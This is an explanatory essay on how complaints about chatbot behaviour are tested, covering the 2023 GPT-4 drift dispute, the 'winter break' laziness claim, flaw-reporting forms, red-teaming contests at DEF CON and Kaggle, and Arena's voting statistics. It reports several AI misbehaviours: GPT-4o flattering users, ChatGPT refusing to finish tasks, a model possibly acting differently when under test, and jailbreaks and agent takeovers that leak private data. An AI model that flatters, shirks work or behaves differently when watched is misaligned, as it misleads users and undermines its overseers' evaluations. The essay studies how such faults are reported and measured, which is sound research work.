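By July 2023, many enthusiasts had been convinced for a couple of months that GPT-4 was getting worse, and a popular theory held that OpenAI had degraded it to save money. OpenAI denied this. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then compared the March and June versions of the model on four tasks. Its accuracy on one task, identifying prime numbers, had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some enthusiasts took the study as proof of what they had noticed, and some news reports declared that ChatGPT was getting stupider. Zou told the magazine that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

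Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, noticed that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), they tested both versions on 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it wasn't. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the guess had changed.

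They had a similar objection to the programming task. The June version had started to put extra text around its code, and Chen and colleagues checked only whether the whole answer would run unedited. The code could therefore have failed the test even if it was as good as before.

Chen and colleagues later tested both primes and non-primes. The revised version of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June figure is consistent with guessing, since a model that always answered "not prime" would score 50% on an even mix. The March figure fits less well, because the March version got most numbers of both kinds right. The choice of non-primes may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30 so that a model could not take shortcuts such as looking at the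 last digit, and easier numbers could have made the March version look more capable.

Both teams agreed that by June the model had stopped writing out its reasoning when told to think step by step. Its answers averaged 638 characters in March and about four in June, when it gave only a verdict. According to the revised paper, the instruction improved accuracy by 24.4 percentage points in March and made almost no difference in June. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the short answers but doubted that the model had lost much of value, since the March version tended to list the possible divisors and then say that none worked, without doing the divisions.

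The study therefore found a behaviour pattern, a prompt that triggers it and how often it occurs. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *Analyzing ChatGPT’s Behavior Shifts over Time*, describe it as part of a wider decline in how well GPT-4 followed instructions. It was a mistake to read the pattern as a loss of ability, because showing such a loss would have required trying other reasonable prompts and finding that none of them restored the old performance. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that slightly different prompts were enough to bring the capability out.

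As they had pointed out in their original reply, this was little comfort to users whose prompts had stopped working. The users' complaint also remained untested. The study compared two dated versions on four tasks, so it gave little evidence of whether ChatGPT had become worse at the work people were giving it. Sceptics thought that people noticed more of its limitations as they used it more. To test that, someone could have mixed old and new answers to users' own prompts and asked the users to judge them without knowing which version had produced each one.

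### The winter break

In late 2023, users began to complain that ChatGPT had become lazy and was refusing to finish tasks. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said this "certainly isn't intentional", according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* One user suggested that the model had learned from its training data that people slow down in December and leave bigger projects until the new year.

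Rob Lynch, a head of product at a legal data company, tested this. On 11 December he reported on X that he had given GPT-4 Turbo the same prompt many times, with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December. The December answers were shorter, and the difference was statistically significant (Science Times, 2023). Semafor reported the difference as 5%.

CIO Dive reported that other people had trouble reproducing this. Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the answer lengths did not follow the bell curve that Lynch's statistical test assumes. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that he found no difference with a more suitable test.

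The failed replications make the claim doubtful but do not rule out a small effect. If the standard deviation of answer length were a quarter of the average length, an investigator would need about 400 answers for each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference, so a replication with fewer runs could easily miss it. Even with more runs, Lynch's design could not show that the season caused a difference between two dates, because small changes in a prompt can alter a model's answers. A test of all twelve months could have checked the winter-break theory's prediction that answers are short around the holidays and longer in every other working month. Even a real 5% difference would hardly explain why ChatGPT refused to finish tasks.

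Users kept complaining about laziness after the theory had faded. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024). Users had probably noticed something real, but the evidence for their favourite explanation was poor.

### What separated the confirmed cases

A complaint can come with shared prompts and transcripts and still misread the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues made their experiments easy to repeat, for which Narayanan and Kapoor thanked them, and this openness exposed the misreading. A precise trigger does not guarantee that a complaint is right either. The winter-break claim specified a date in the system prompt but was not confirmed, while the confirmed complaints about flattery specified only the new version. Prompts and triggers are useful because they let other people test a complaint.

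Controls mattered more. Land and Bartolo compared models that shared a tokenizer but not their training data. OpenAI measured how often goblins were mentioned with and without the Nerdy instructions, and Anthropic tested Claude Code with and without each line of its instructions. Each comparison could have shown that the suspected cause was wrong. The prime-number test lacked such a comparison until someone added numbers that were not prime. No such comparison has been published for the flattery case, so its cause is the least certain of the confirmed cases.

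Users were right that GPT-4o flattered them and that Claude Code had become forgetful. Claims about hidden causes and abilities, such as the idea that a model had learned to do less work in December, did badly. Users' explanations of a chatbot's behaviour deserve much less trust than their descriptions of it, because they can see what it does but not why.

The dated cases also suggest what makes a fault quick to find.

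| Fault | Where it appeared | Start | Fix or start of rollback | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | The new version, for its users generally | 24 April 2025 | 28 April | 4 |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | A small share of requests to three models | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Misrouted requests to Claude | 0.8% of requests to one model at first | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
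| Repeated clearing in Claude Code | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Length limits in Claude Code | All sessions with the new instruction | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The developers began to undo the two most widespread faults within four days, although Anthropic was already investigating complaints when it introduced the length limits. The stray characters reached few people but were clearly not normal variation. The misrouted requests were uncommon, had vague effects and lasted longest. These are only five cases, but how long the faults lasted fits the arithmetic of false reports. Vague complaints need more supporting detail, which is one reason some projects now use standard report forms.

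### Which cases become known

Apart from the glitch tokens, every confirmed case here is one that a developer chose to explain. Only OpenAI could search ChatGPT's traffic for mentions of goblins, and only Anthropic could discover that its servers were misdirecting requests. If a company investigates a complaint and finds nothing, or finds something it would rather not discuss, it has little reason to publish a detailed account. Outsiders don't know how many waves of complaints the companies investigated, so these cases cannot show what proportion of complaints are justified.

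Publicity also influences the choice. OpenAI had told Codex, its programming assistant, never to mention goblins or other creatures unless they were relevant. According to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, Wired drew attention to the instruction, and people speculated about it for days before OpenAI explained it. Futurism also notes that the explanation came after the media had taken an interest. OpenAI might never have explained a habit that was less amusing and drew less attention.

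Companies also tend to favour explanations that are acceptable to them when they publish an account of a problem. Anthropic says it never reduces Claude's quality because of demand or server load, and when critics accused it of not being open in 2026, it told Fortune (2026) that the problems had "specific technical causes" which it had documented in full. The technical detail makes this credible, and Stella Laurenzo's audit of her own session records independently supports part of it, but no outsider can inspect the servers. The 2023 complaints about GPT-4 may look weaker than the later ones partly because OpenAI responded with a denial and a promised fix, and did not publish a comparable investigation.

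Outsiders can reduce this dependence by collecting evidence before anything goes wrong. Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June versions only because OpenAI still offered both, and according to Narayanan and Kapoor, it kept such versions for just a few months. A user who saves a set of prompts and runs each one many times while the model is behaving well can compare those results with results from after the next update, even if the developer doesn't explain what it changed.

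## Structured reports, public testing events and bounties

Suppose a user complains that a programming assistant "lied about running the tests". The complaint leaves out details that an investigator needs to replay the request.

| What the report should state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The model, its version and how the user reached it | The investigator tests a different system |
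| Settings, including any standing instructions | An effect of the instructions looks like a habit of the model |
| The full transcript | An earlier message that set off the behaviour is missing |
| What the user was trying to do | A fluent answer to the wrong question looks like a success |
| The result the user expected and the one the user got | Nobody can define a hit before the replay begins |
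| The number of attempts, including those that went well | One failure in one attempt looks the same as one in fifty |

Most reporting forms handle the first of these badly. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026, *FLARE-AI*) compared 12 systems for reporting faults in AI and found that most collect only the model's name or leave other details to an open text box. Developers told the researchers that they need more information. People use Claude on Anthropic's website, through its API and inside other companies' products, in several versions and modes, and an engineer has to know which of these a report concerns. During the Claude Code complaints of 2026, programmers who sent requests directly to the model were unaffected, so an investigator who knew only the model's name could have tested a request that way and found nothing wrong.

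The user can easily supply the number of attempts. If the user sends the same request ten more times and gets the false claim twice, the 95% interval for the rate is about 6% to 51%, which gives only a rough idea of how often the model makes the claim. But even at 6%, an investigator who makes 100 runs is almost certain to see the behaviour at least once, so the report is worth testing.

Every extra question also gives people a reason to abandon the form. The forms that Longpre and colleagues compared range from 7 fields, for OpenAI's security bounty, to 53, for a database of attacks on AI systems run by the research organisation MITRE. People who file reports told the researchers they wanted short forms, while people who receive reports wanted enough detail for triage, the sorting of reports before anyone tests them. The researchers' own form, FLARE-AI, has six required fields and at most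 30 in total, and shows a question only if earlier answers make it relevant. They have not yet measured whether this design brings in more or better reports.

### MonitrLLM

MonitrLLM, a browser extension that 26 students tried for two weeks, collects some of these details while the user still has the conversation open. After a conversation with ChatGPT, the student clicks the extension's icon and describes the interaction, its purpose and how it went. The student also pastes in a link to the conversation and gives a satisfaction score.

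The link comes from ChatGPT's sharing feature. The extension checks the link's format, and the project's server uses the link to fetch the full transcript, which it stores with the student's answers. Students don't need an account, since the extension creates a random identifier when they install it, and they can view or delete their reports at any time.

Of the 206 reports, 12 were unusable because the shared link to the transcript no longer worked. That left 194 conversations from 25 students. Two of the researchers independently read every conversation, starting with the student's notes to learn what the student had wanted. For each one, they recorded the type of request, the context, the subject and the type of failure, if any. They then compared their labels and discussed the differences until they agreed, which never took more than two rounds. Ojewale and colleagues calculated how often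 the two had agreed at first but do not report the figure, so it is hard to judge how much the labels depend on who assigned them.

The two researchers counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's notes or rating indicated that the student had not achieved the goal. This kept them from imposing their own standard of success, but it also excluded errors the student missed. They classed only seven conversations as factual errors, which Ojewale and colleagues consider a lower bound. The most common failure, in 15 of the 45 failed conversations, was that ChatGPT answered a different question from the one the student meant. In ten others, repeated attempts never produced a usable result. In 11, the student was clearly dissatisfied, but neither the notes nor the transcript explained why.

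The notes help explain how satisfaction could average 4.19 out of 5 despite a failure rate of 23.1%. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and gave the conversation 4 out of 5, but noted that about a tenth of what ChatGPT said was inaccurate. Nothing in the transcript marked the conversation as a failure. Even the failed conversations averaged 3.02, just above the middle of the scale.

Students reported failure in 30% of conversations with follow-up messages and in 12% of single exchanges, which is the 2.5-fold difference. This does not show that long conversations cause failures, because a bad answer gives students a reason to write again, and difficult tasks may lead to both more messages and more failures. Programming requests, for instance, had follow-ups in 80% of cases and failures in 32%. The difference is also less certain than it would be with 194 independent conversations, because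 each student contributed about eight on average and one person's conversations tend to be alike.

All the students attended one university in the north-eastern United States. The researchers encouraged them to report at least one conversation a day, good or bad, and entered them in a raffle for six $50 gift cards. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a later version could also collect a random sample of each volunteer's conversations. Comparing the failure rates in the two sets would show how much the volunteers' choices of what to report distort the result.

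MonitrLLM's form has no fields for the model's version, its settings or the number of attempts, so its reports are much more useful for understanding what went wrong for a particular person than for reproducing the problem. The pilot covered only ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether a problem came from the model or from the product around it.

### Reports to developers

MonitrLLM's reports went to researchers, who could count failures but not fix them. People who want a fault fixed usually have to contact the developer. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), they tend to either email the company and hear nothing more or post about the fault on social media, and neither ensures that the company will fix it.

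In March 2025, 34 authors led by Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, proposed an alternative in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises the proposal's three main parts: a standard report, legal protection for testers and a centre that shares reports between companies.

The standard report identifies the system, the time, the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates, and includes tags to help set priorities. If the flaw is in what a model writes, the proposal also recommends measuring how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. The report can then support a claim about how common the flaw is, as well as a claim that it can occur.

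Testers need legal protection because many companies' terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and these terms could be read broadly enough to cover ordinary testing. The proposal asks companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. It also asks them not to close these researchers' accounts as punishment. Without this protection, careful testers are probably most at risk, since a company is more likely to notice 2,000 automated requests than a single odd question.

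The third part, a Disclosure Coordination Center, would pass each report to every company it might concern and, after a delay, to the public. The main reason for this is that a flaw in one model often exists in others. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs public contests to break AI agents, counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in one month. Zou (2025) reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of the attacks also worked on other models, depending on the model. A report about one company's model therefore gives other companies good reason to run the same test, but it doesn't prove that their models have the flaw.

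The delay gives companies time to repair a flaw before attackers learn about it. This is a strong reason for secrecy when the flaw lets someone take control of an agent, but a much weaker one when the problem is a habit such as flattery, which ordinary users would benefit from knowing about immediately.

### Flaws and incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of incidents reported in the news, involving any company's AI systems. A flaw is a broader category than an incident. Longpre and colleagues define it as conditions or behaviour that would allow a breach of policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not it has harmed anyone yet.

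Two entries in the database concern lawyers who filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot had invented, ChatGPT in one and Google's Bard in the other. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, ask whether such incidents are to be expected from a known error rate or are a sign of a deeper problem. News reports cannot settle this, because they don't record how many lawyers received real cases or noticed the invented ones in time. Someone could measure the error rate for a flaw report by asking the model for case law several hundred times and checking the answers. That test would not show whether lawyers would file the invented cases, for which the database is better evidence.

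### How far developers have adopted such channels

By late 2026, developers had adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all accept reports from outsiders, but most of their programmes are for security vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems, of which only three allow anonymous reports and eight have some process for coordinating with other organisations. They found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. Many smaller companies have no channel for reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) identified 96 companies that sold AI products but gave outsiders no way to report a vulnerability.

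In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems that are not conventional security vulnerabilities. It covers problems such as attacks that take control of a user's agent and make it leak private information, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety rules, although OpenAI runs private contests for some of these. Flattery would be eligible only if a reporter could persuade OpenAI that it led directly to harm and had a specific fix.

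The 50% rule spares OpenAI from investigating attacks that work only occasionally, but some of those are serious. If an attack works one time in ten, someone who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many runs a reporter must make. An attack that works 30% of the time has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least five times in ten runs, which would make it appear to qualify.

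Sharing between companies is less advanced. In July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced a public demonstration of FLARE-AI. A user fills in one form and selects the developers, databases and public bodies that should receive it. At launch, the system could deliver reports to only a few organisations, and users had to download the report and send it to the others themselves.

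Legal protection is also incomplete. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, has published a framework for authorising and protecting people who test AI in good faith, according to MSSP Alert. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about the jailbreaks they found.

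### DEF CON

At a public testing event, the organisers choose the model, record the conversations and have people judge the results. This provides several details that ordinary complaints lack. DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, held a large event like this in 2023, where visitors earned points by completing set challenges against several companies' chatbots.

At a second event, in August 2024, participants looked for flaws in OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open language model. A flaw meant unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope described in OLMo's documentation, called a model card. The organisers had deliberately filled the model card with claims that no model could live up to. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

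A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged whether each reported flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether the behaviour contradicted the model card. The panel did the quickest checks first and returned most reports at that stage because the flaw was not significant enough. The most common reason for rejection was that a report gave only one example of a known type of failure. In computer security, one working example can prove a vulnerability, so many of the hackers were not used to collecting a body of evidence. By the end, several were producing good reports.

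The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't submit only the failures. Spot checks still found several reports whose data contradicted their arguments. Participants also couldn't label each answer in the software, for example as safe or unsafe, so they had to explain their judgements in free text. McGregor and colleagues consider labelling the most valuable feature to add. Labels would not have settled every case, since whether an answer is harmful can depend on a country's laws or on why the user wants the information.

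While reviewing reports, the panel discovered that the event's safety filter was more permissive than intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, it sent OLMo the request again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer. Many reports therefore reflected the filter's effect as well as OLMo's own behaviour, and participants had no way to know this.

One participant with a background in policy research noticed that the model card's broad claims could include legal advice, and showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes invented parts of it. The panel then changed the card to say that OLMo was not intended for legal advice. According to McGregor and colleagues, this change makes incidents like those involving the two lawyers much less likely among responsible users. However, the model stayed the same, so people who never read the card could still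 get the same bad advice. If a flaw is defined as a departure from the documentation, a developer can remove it by editing the documentation.

### The Penn State and Kaggle competitions

A competition at Penn State University challenged participants to write prompts that would make AI tools produce biased output. Guo, Venkit and colleagues (2025) analysed the prompts and answers in *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* and found reproducible biases in eight categories. The competition specified the fault in advance and did not rely on a model card to define it, so a developer could not have disqualified a finding by disclaiming the bias. Because participants wrote the prompts to elicit bias, the results show that the tools can produce it repeatedly, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

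The study also classified participants' strategies. This could help developers because non-experts may think of approaches that a professional tester would not.

In August 2025, OpenAI launched a contest for its model gpt-oss-20b on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the prize fund was $500,000 and that the model could run on most desktops and laptops with 16 GB of memory. Participants could download the model, so anyone who doubted a result could repeat the test on the same version, even years later. According to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from the research centre of one successful team, the contest attracted over 5,900 participants and the top 20 came from a field of more than 600.

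Each team could submit up to five distinct problems, according to a listing of the contest, *Red‑Teaming Challenge*. For each problem, the team had to provide a reproducible report, the data and an account of how it found the problem. The limit gave teams a reason to choose their best findings and prevented them from winning by submitting hundreds of small variations.

Results that a jury has praised still need to be checked by rerunning the tests. In the *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a participant called ndurner received an honourable mention, and the jury praised the entry's work on whether the model behaves differently when it appears to be under test. In a later report, ndurner corrected a chart from the entry that had used the wrong baseline. The error had reversed the direction of a change in how often the model complied with requests. The later report included the exact prompts,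 the code and the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), so other people could check the correction.

### What prizes encourage people to report

The main objection to such contests is that prizes reward striking single failures over common ones. At DEF CON in 2024, the panel at first refused to pay for single examples, which frustrated participants. It then introduced a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts and kept a $500 bounty for evidence of systematic failure. Participants then submitted many individual jailbreaks. By the end of the first day, the panel had stopped paying $50 for these and required evidence of a more general failure.

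The $50 bounty for a single example pays better per hour if systematic evidence takes more than ten times as long to collect. Single examples are also safer for someone who is unsure what the judges want.

One security engineer began with single jailbreaks and was annoyed when the panel stopped paying for them. After several discussions with the panel, he produced systematic evidence and won two $500 bounties, plus $1,000 for the best body of work. The remaining $350 of his $2,350 total is equivalent to seven of the small bounties. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early payments. They recommend limited rewards for single examples, with systematic failures as the main goal. This is one person's experience, and the panel also gave him a lot of individual advice, so the payments may not fully explain his success.

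The 2024 rule therefore deals with only part of the objection. It can get people to show that a failure is repeatable, but a repeatable failure may still be rare in practice. A jailbreak might work on 90% of the prompts a hacker designs for it and never occur in an ordinary conversation. The panel would also have accepted harmless answers that contradicted the model card, but most participants tried to get past the safety filter. OpenAI's 50% rule likewise measures only how reliably an attack works once someone attempts it.

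Prizes may not be the main reason for this focus, since people who attend a hacking conference probably enjoy breaking into things anyway. The students who used MonitrLLM had a chance to win a gift card whatever kind of problem they reported, and they mostly described misunderstood questions and wasted effort. But they were also a different group with a different task, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of prizes. An organiser could do that by recruiting one group and randomly assigning its members to different payment rules.

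Requiring novelty more clearly biases results against common failures. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, notes that the Kaggle contest rewarded previously unidentified vulnerabilities. The more people encounter a failure, the more likely someone is to have already reported it. The rule makes sense if a developer wants to learn about unknown problems, but it makes the winning entries a poor guide to what usually goes wrong.

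To find common failures, an organiser could give participants a random sample of real requests, with users' permission, and pay them according to how many of the model's answers show the behaviour they identify. Judges could also score how much each behaviour matters to users, to discourage trivial findings. Participants could look for patterns in one half of the sample and the organiser could measure them in the other half, so that nobody would be paid for a pattern that arose by chance.

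## Votes between two answers

Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, requires much less of its contributors than a bounty does. A visitor writes a prompt and gets answers side by side from two models that the site chooses. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models, then votes that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, they are tied or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

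Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena* that the site asks voters to compare answers because it would be difficult to get so many people to mark them by the same standard. The site also filters out conversations that mention a model or company by name, since those voters may know whose answer they are judging.

LMSYS, a research group from several universities, launched the site as Chatbot Arena in April 2023. It was later renamed LMArena, then became an independent company, and took its present name, Arena, in January 2026. It had about 240,000 votes by January 2024 and over 3 million by April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Arena now claims more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. But in February 2026 it put the votes behind one of its products at just over 5 million, so the two totals probably count different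 things.

### From votes to scores

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, to turn votes into one score for each chatbot. The model gives every competitor a positive number u for its strength. As *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains, it assumes that the probability of choosing one of two options is proportional to that option's strength:

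P(A beats B) = u_A / (u_A + u_B)

If A is one and a half times as strong as B, it wins 1.5 out of every 2.5 votes, or 60%. Only the ratio of the strengths matters, so one can replace them with scores whose differences matter instead. Arena's scale, which comes from chess, sets the score R to 400 × log₁₀(u) plus a constant. The formula then becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of the votes between them, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Adding 1,000 points to every score would not change these predictions. A score of 1500 therefore means nothing by itself, and scores from separate leaderboards cannot be meaningfully compared.

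Arena estimates the scores from the votes by maximum likelihood. For any proposed set of scores, the formula gives the probability of each recorded vote, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole record. A computer adjusts the scores until that product is as large as possible. Each chatbot's predicted total wins across all opponents then equal its actual total. If only two chatbots compete and A wins 60 votes out of 100, its lead is 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points. A tie can count as half a win for each side.

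With three chatbots, the scores may not fit the votes for every pair. Suppose each pair gets 100 votes. Voters prefer A to B 60 times and B to C 60 times, but split evenly between A and C. The best-fitting scores place A 23 points above B and B 23 points above C. These scores predict that A beats B in 53% of votes and C in 57%, but the actual shares are 60% and 50%. A chatbot's score is thus a kind of average over its opponents and can poorly predict the result against any one of them.

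A chatbot's score could therefore depend on which opponents it meets. Arena shows some pairs more often than others, mainly those that are close in strength and need more votes to separate. To correct for this, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote in inverse proportion to the chance that the site would show that pair. They also calculate the confidence intervals with a method that still works in large samples when the Bradley-Terry assumption is false. A chatbot's rank is one plus the number of rivals whose entire interval lies above its own, so chatbots with overlapping intervals often share a rank.

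### The leaderboard of November 2026

ITHome (2026) published the top of Arena's text leaderboard for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026. The last column shows the leader's expected share of decided votes against each rival, calculated with the formula above.

| Chatbot | Score | Votes | Leader's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 | 51% |
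| Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 | 52% |
| Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 | 53% |

The first and fifth chatbots are 21 points apart. Since 10^(−21/400) is about 0.886, the leader should win 1/1.886 of the votes, or 53%. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the true gap is probably between 9 and 33 points, which corresponds to 51% to 55% of votes. Even against the chatbot in 30th place, which scored 1482, the leader would win only about 56%.

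The ranking also looks more exact than it is. Applying Chiang and colleagues' rule to the published, rounded intervals puts the first four chatbots in joint first place and the next six in joint third.

New chatbots' scores have wide intervals because they have few votes, and halving an interval takes about four times as many votes. In July 2026, Arena introduced automatic scores that it shows while votes accumulate. Anyone who cites a new chatbot's score as evidence of what people prefer should check whether it is automatic or based on votes.

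These numbers don't show how a chatbot behaves. An accurate but dull chatbot could have the same score as a charming but careless one. Researchers have to read the answers to find out what voters responded to.

### Voters became harder to please

Voters use three of the four buttons to compare the answers with each other, and the fourth, "both are bad", to compare them with what they consider good enough. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used this difference to test sceptics' suggestion that the 2023 complaints about GPT-4 arose because users had changed, not the model. They examined 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all between models with fixed versions.

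For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that met often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. Voters' choices between the two answers were more stable, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of decided votes showed no trend.

The rise also appeared when the researchers followed the same voters over time, so a change in who was voting does not explain it. People who arrived later were stricter from their first recorded vote, which fits the idea that better models elsewhere had raised everyone's expectations. However, the study identified voters by network address, which several people can share. The data also did not include the text of the prompts. The researchers controlled for language, length and seven labels of difficulty, but people may have asked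 harder questions within those categories.

Complaints about a model can therefore increase while the model stays the same, though this does not prove that the complaints of 2023 were mistaken. Chen, Zheng and Zhu partly corrected for this by estimating each month's change in voters' strictness from votes on other models and subtracting it. This reduced the average rise in a model's "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer who tracks complaints could do something similar by having users judge an old, unchanged model alongside the current one.

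### How much length and formatting matter

In 2024, Arena's users wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and why Claude ranked so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether the style of the answers was responsible. The Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression, in which the logarithm of the odds that A wins equals the difference between two coefficients, one for each model. LMSYS added four more terms, for the answers' length and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages:

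log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature. For length, z starts from the difference divided by the sum, so 20 extra tokens matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Each γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The β values then rank the models as if their answers did not differ in these four features.

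Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. LMSYS normalised the differences first. If it did so by dividing by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. This advantage is equivalent to 43 points, nearly the whole gap between the 1st and 30th chatbots of November 2026.

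The adjustment changed some ranks considerably.

| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

A small coefficient can still affect the ranking of a model with an unusual style. Claude 3 Opus rose to 8th on all prompts when LMSYS adjusted for formatting alone, but only to 14th when it adjusted for length alone.

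The coefficients describe what is correlated with winning, which may not cause it. A long answer may win because it looks thorough or because it contains the explanation the user needed. In the second case, the adjustment penalises a model for being useful. LMSYS acknowledges this and says it hopes to run randomised trials. One such trial could show some voters an answer and others a padded version with the same content.

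*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended the method to emojis and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. The analysis has the same weakness, since cheerful answers may also be better answers.

### Searching votes for unknown traits

Style control can measure only the features someone thought to include. Two later methods search the answers for traits that nobody specified in advance.

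In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) look for traits that distinguish one model from another. They wanted to know why Llama-3-70b did about as well on Arena as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which beat it on standard benchmarks. Their program gives GPT-4o small batches of prompts with both models' answers and asks it to propose differences, such as a formal or a friendly tone. Two other language models then judge which answer in each pair has more of each proposed trait. Each judges every pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and the program ignores verdicts that change with the order.

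The program keeps a trait only if it passes two tests. The judges' agreement on the trait must score at least 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trait must also appear more consistently in one model's answers than in the other's. A regression then tests how well the remaining traits predict which model wrote an answer and which answer the voter chose. Finally, the program returns to the pairs where it misidentified which model wrote which answer and looks for traits it missed.

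Llama was funnier and friendlier than its two rivals, used more formatting and commented much less on ethics. It also used "I", "we" and "you" about three times as often. Arena's voters tended to prefer answers with more humour, more formatting and less about ethics, which may explain part of Llama's high rank. However, funnier answers tended to win on writing prompts and lose on science and programming prompts.

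The traits found by the search identified the model in 80% of cases but predicted the voter's choice in only about 60%, where chance is 50%. Ten obvious traits that GPT-4o listed without seeing the answers identified the model less often, in 72% of cases, but predicted choices just as well.

Both models in a pair answer the same prompt, so a difference between them can't come from users asking for different things, as it can in ordinary complaints. But the traits are only candidate behaviour patterns until someone tests them on new answers. Dunlap and colleagues warn that a second run of the program can produce different traits and that its inexpensive judges are often wrong.

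In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) focus on the votes. They first convert each whole answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. This limit makes each feature more likely to capture a single recognisable contrast, such as refusing versus trying to help.

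The features have no names at first, so a language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the answers differ. A second model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and Movva and colleagues discard the description if the resulting labels don't match the feature. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length stays the same.

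Movva and colleagues ran the method on seven collections of human preferences, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On Arena, headings, lists and similar formatting raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. Refusals had the largest effect, lowering it by 31 points. In the strongest examples they read, one model had rightly refused a harmful request, but voters overwhelmingly chose the other model's answer, which was often unsafe.

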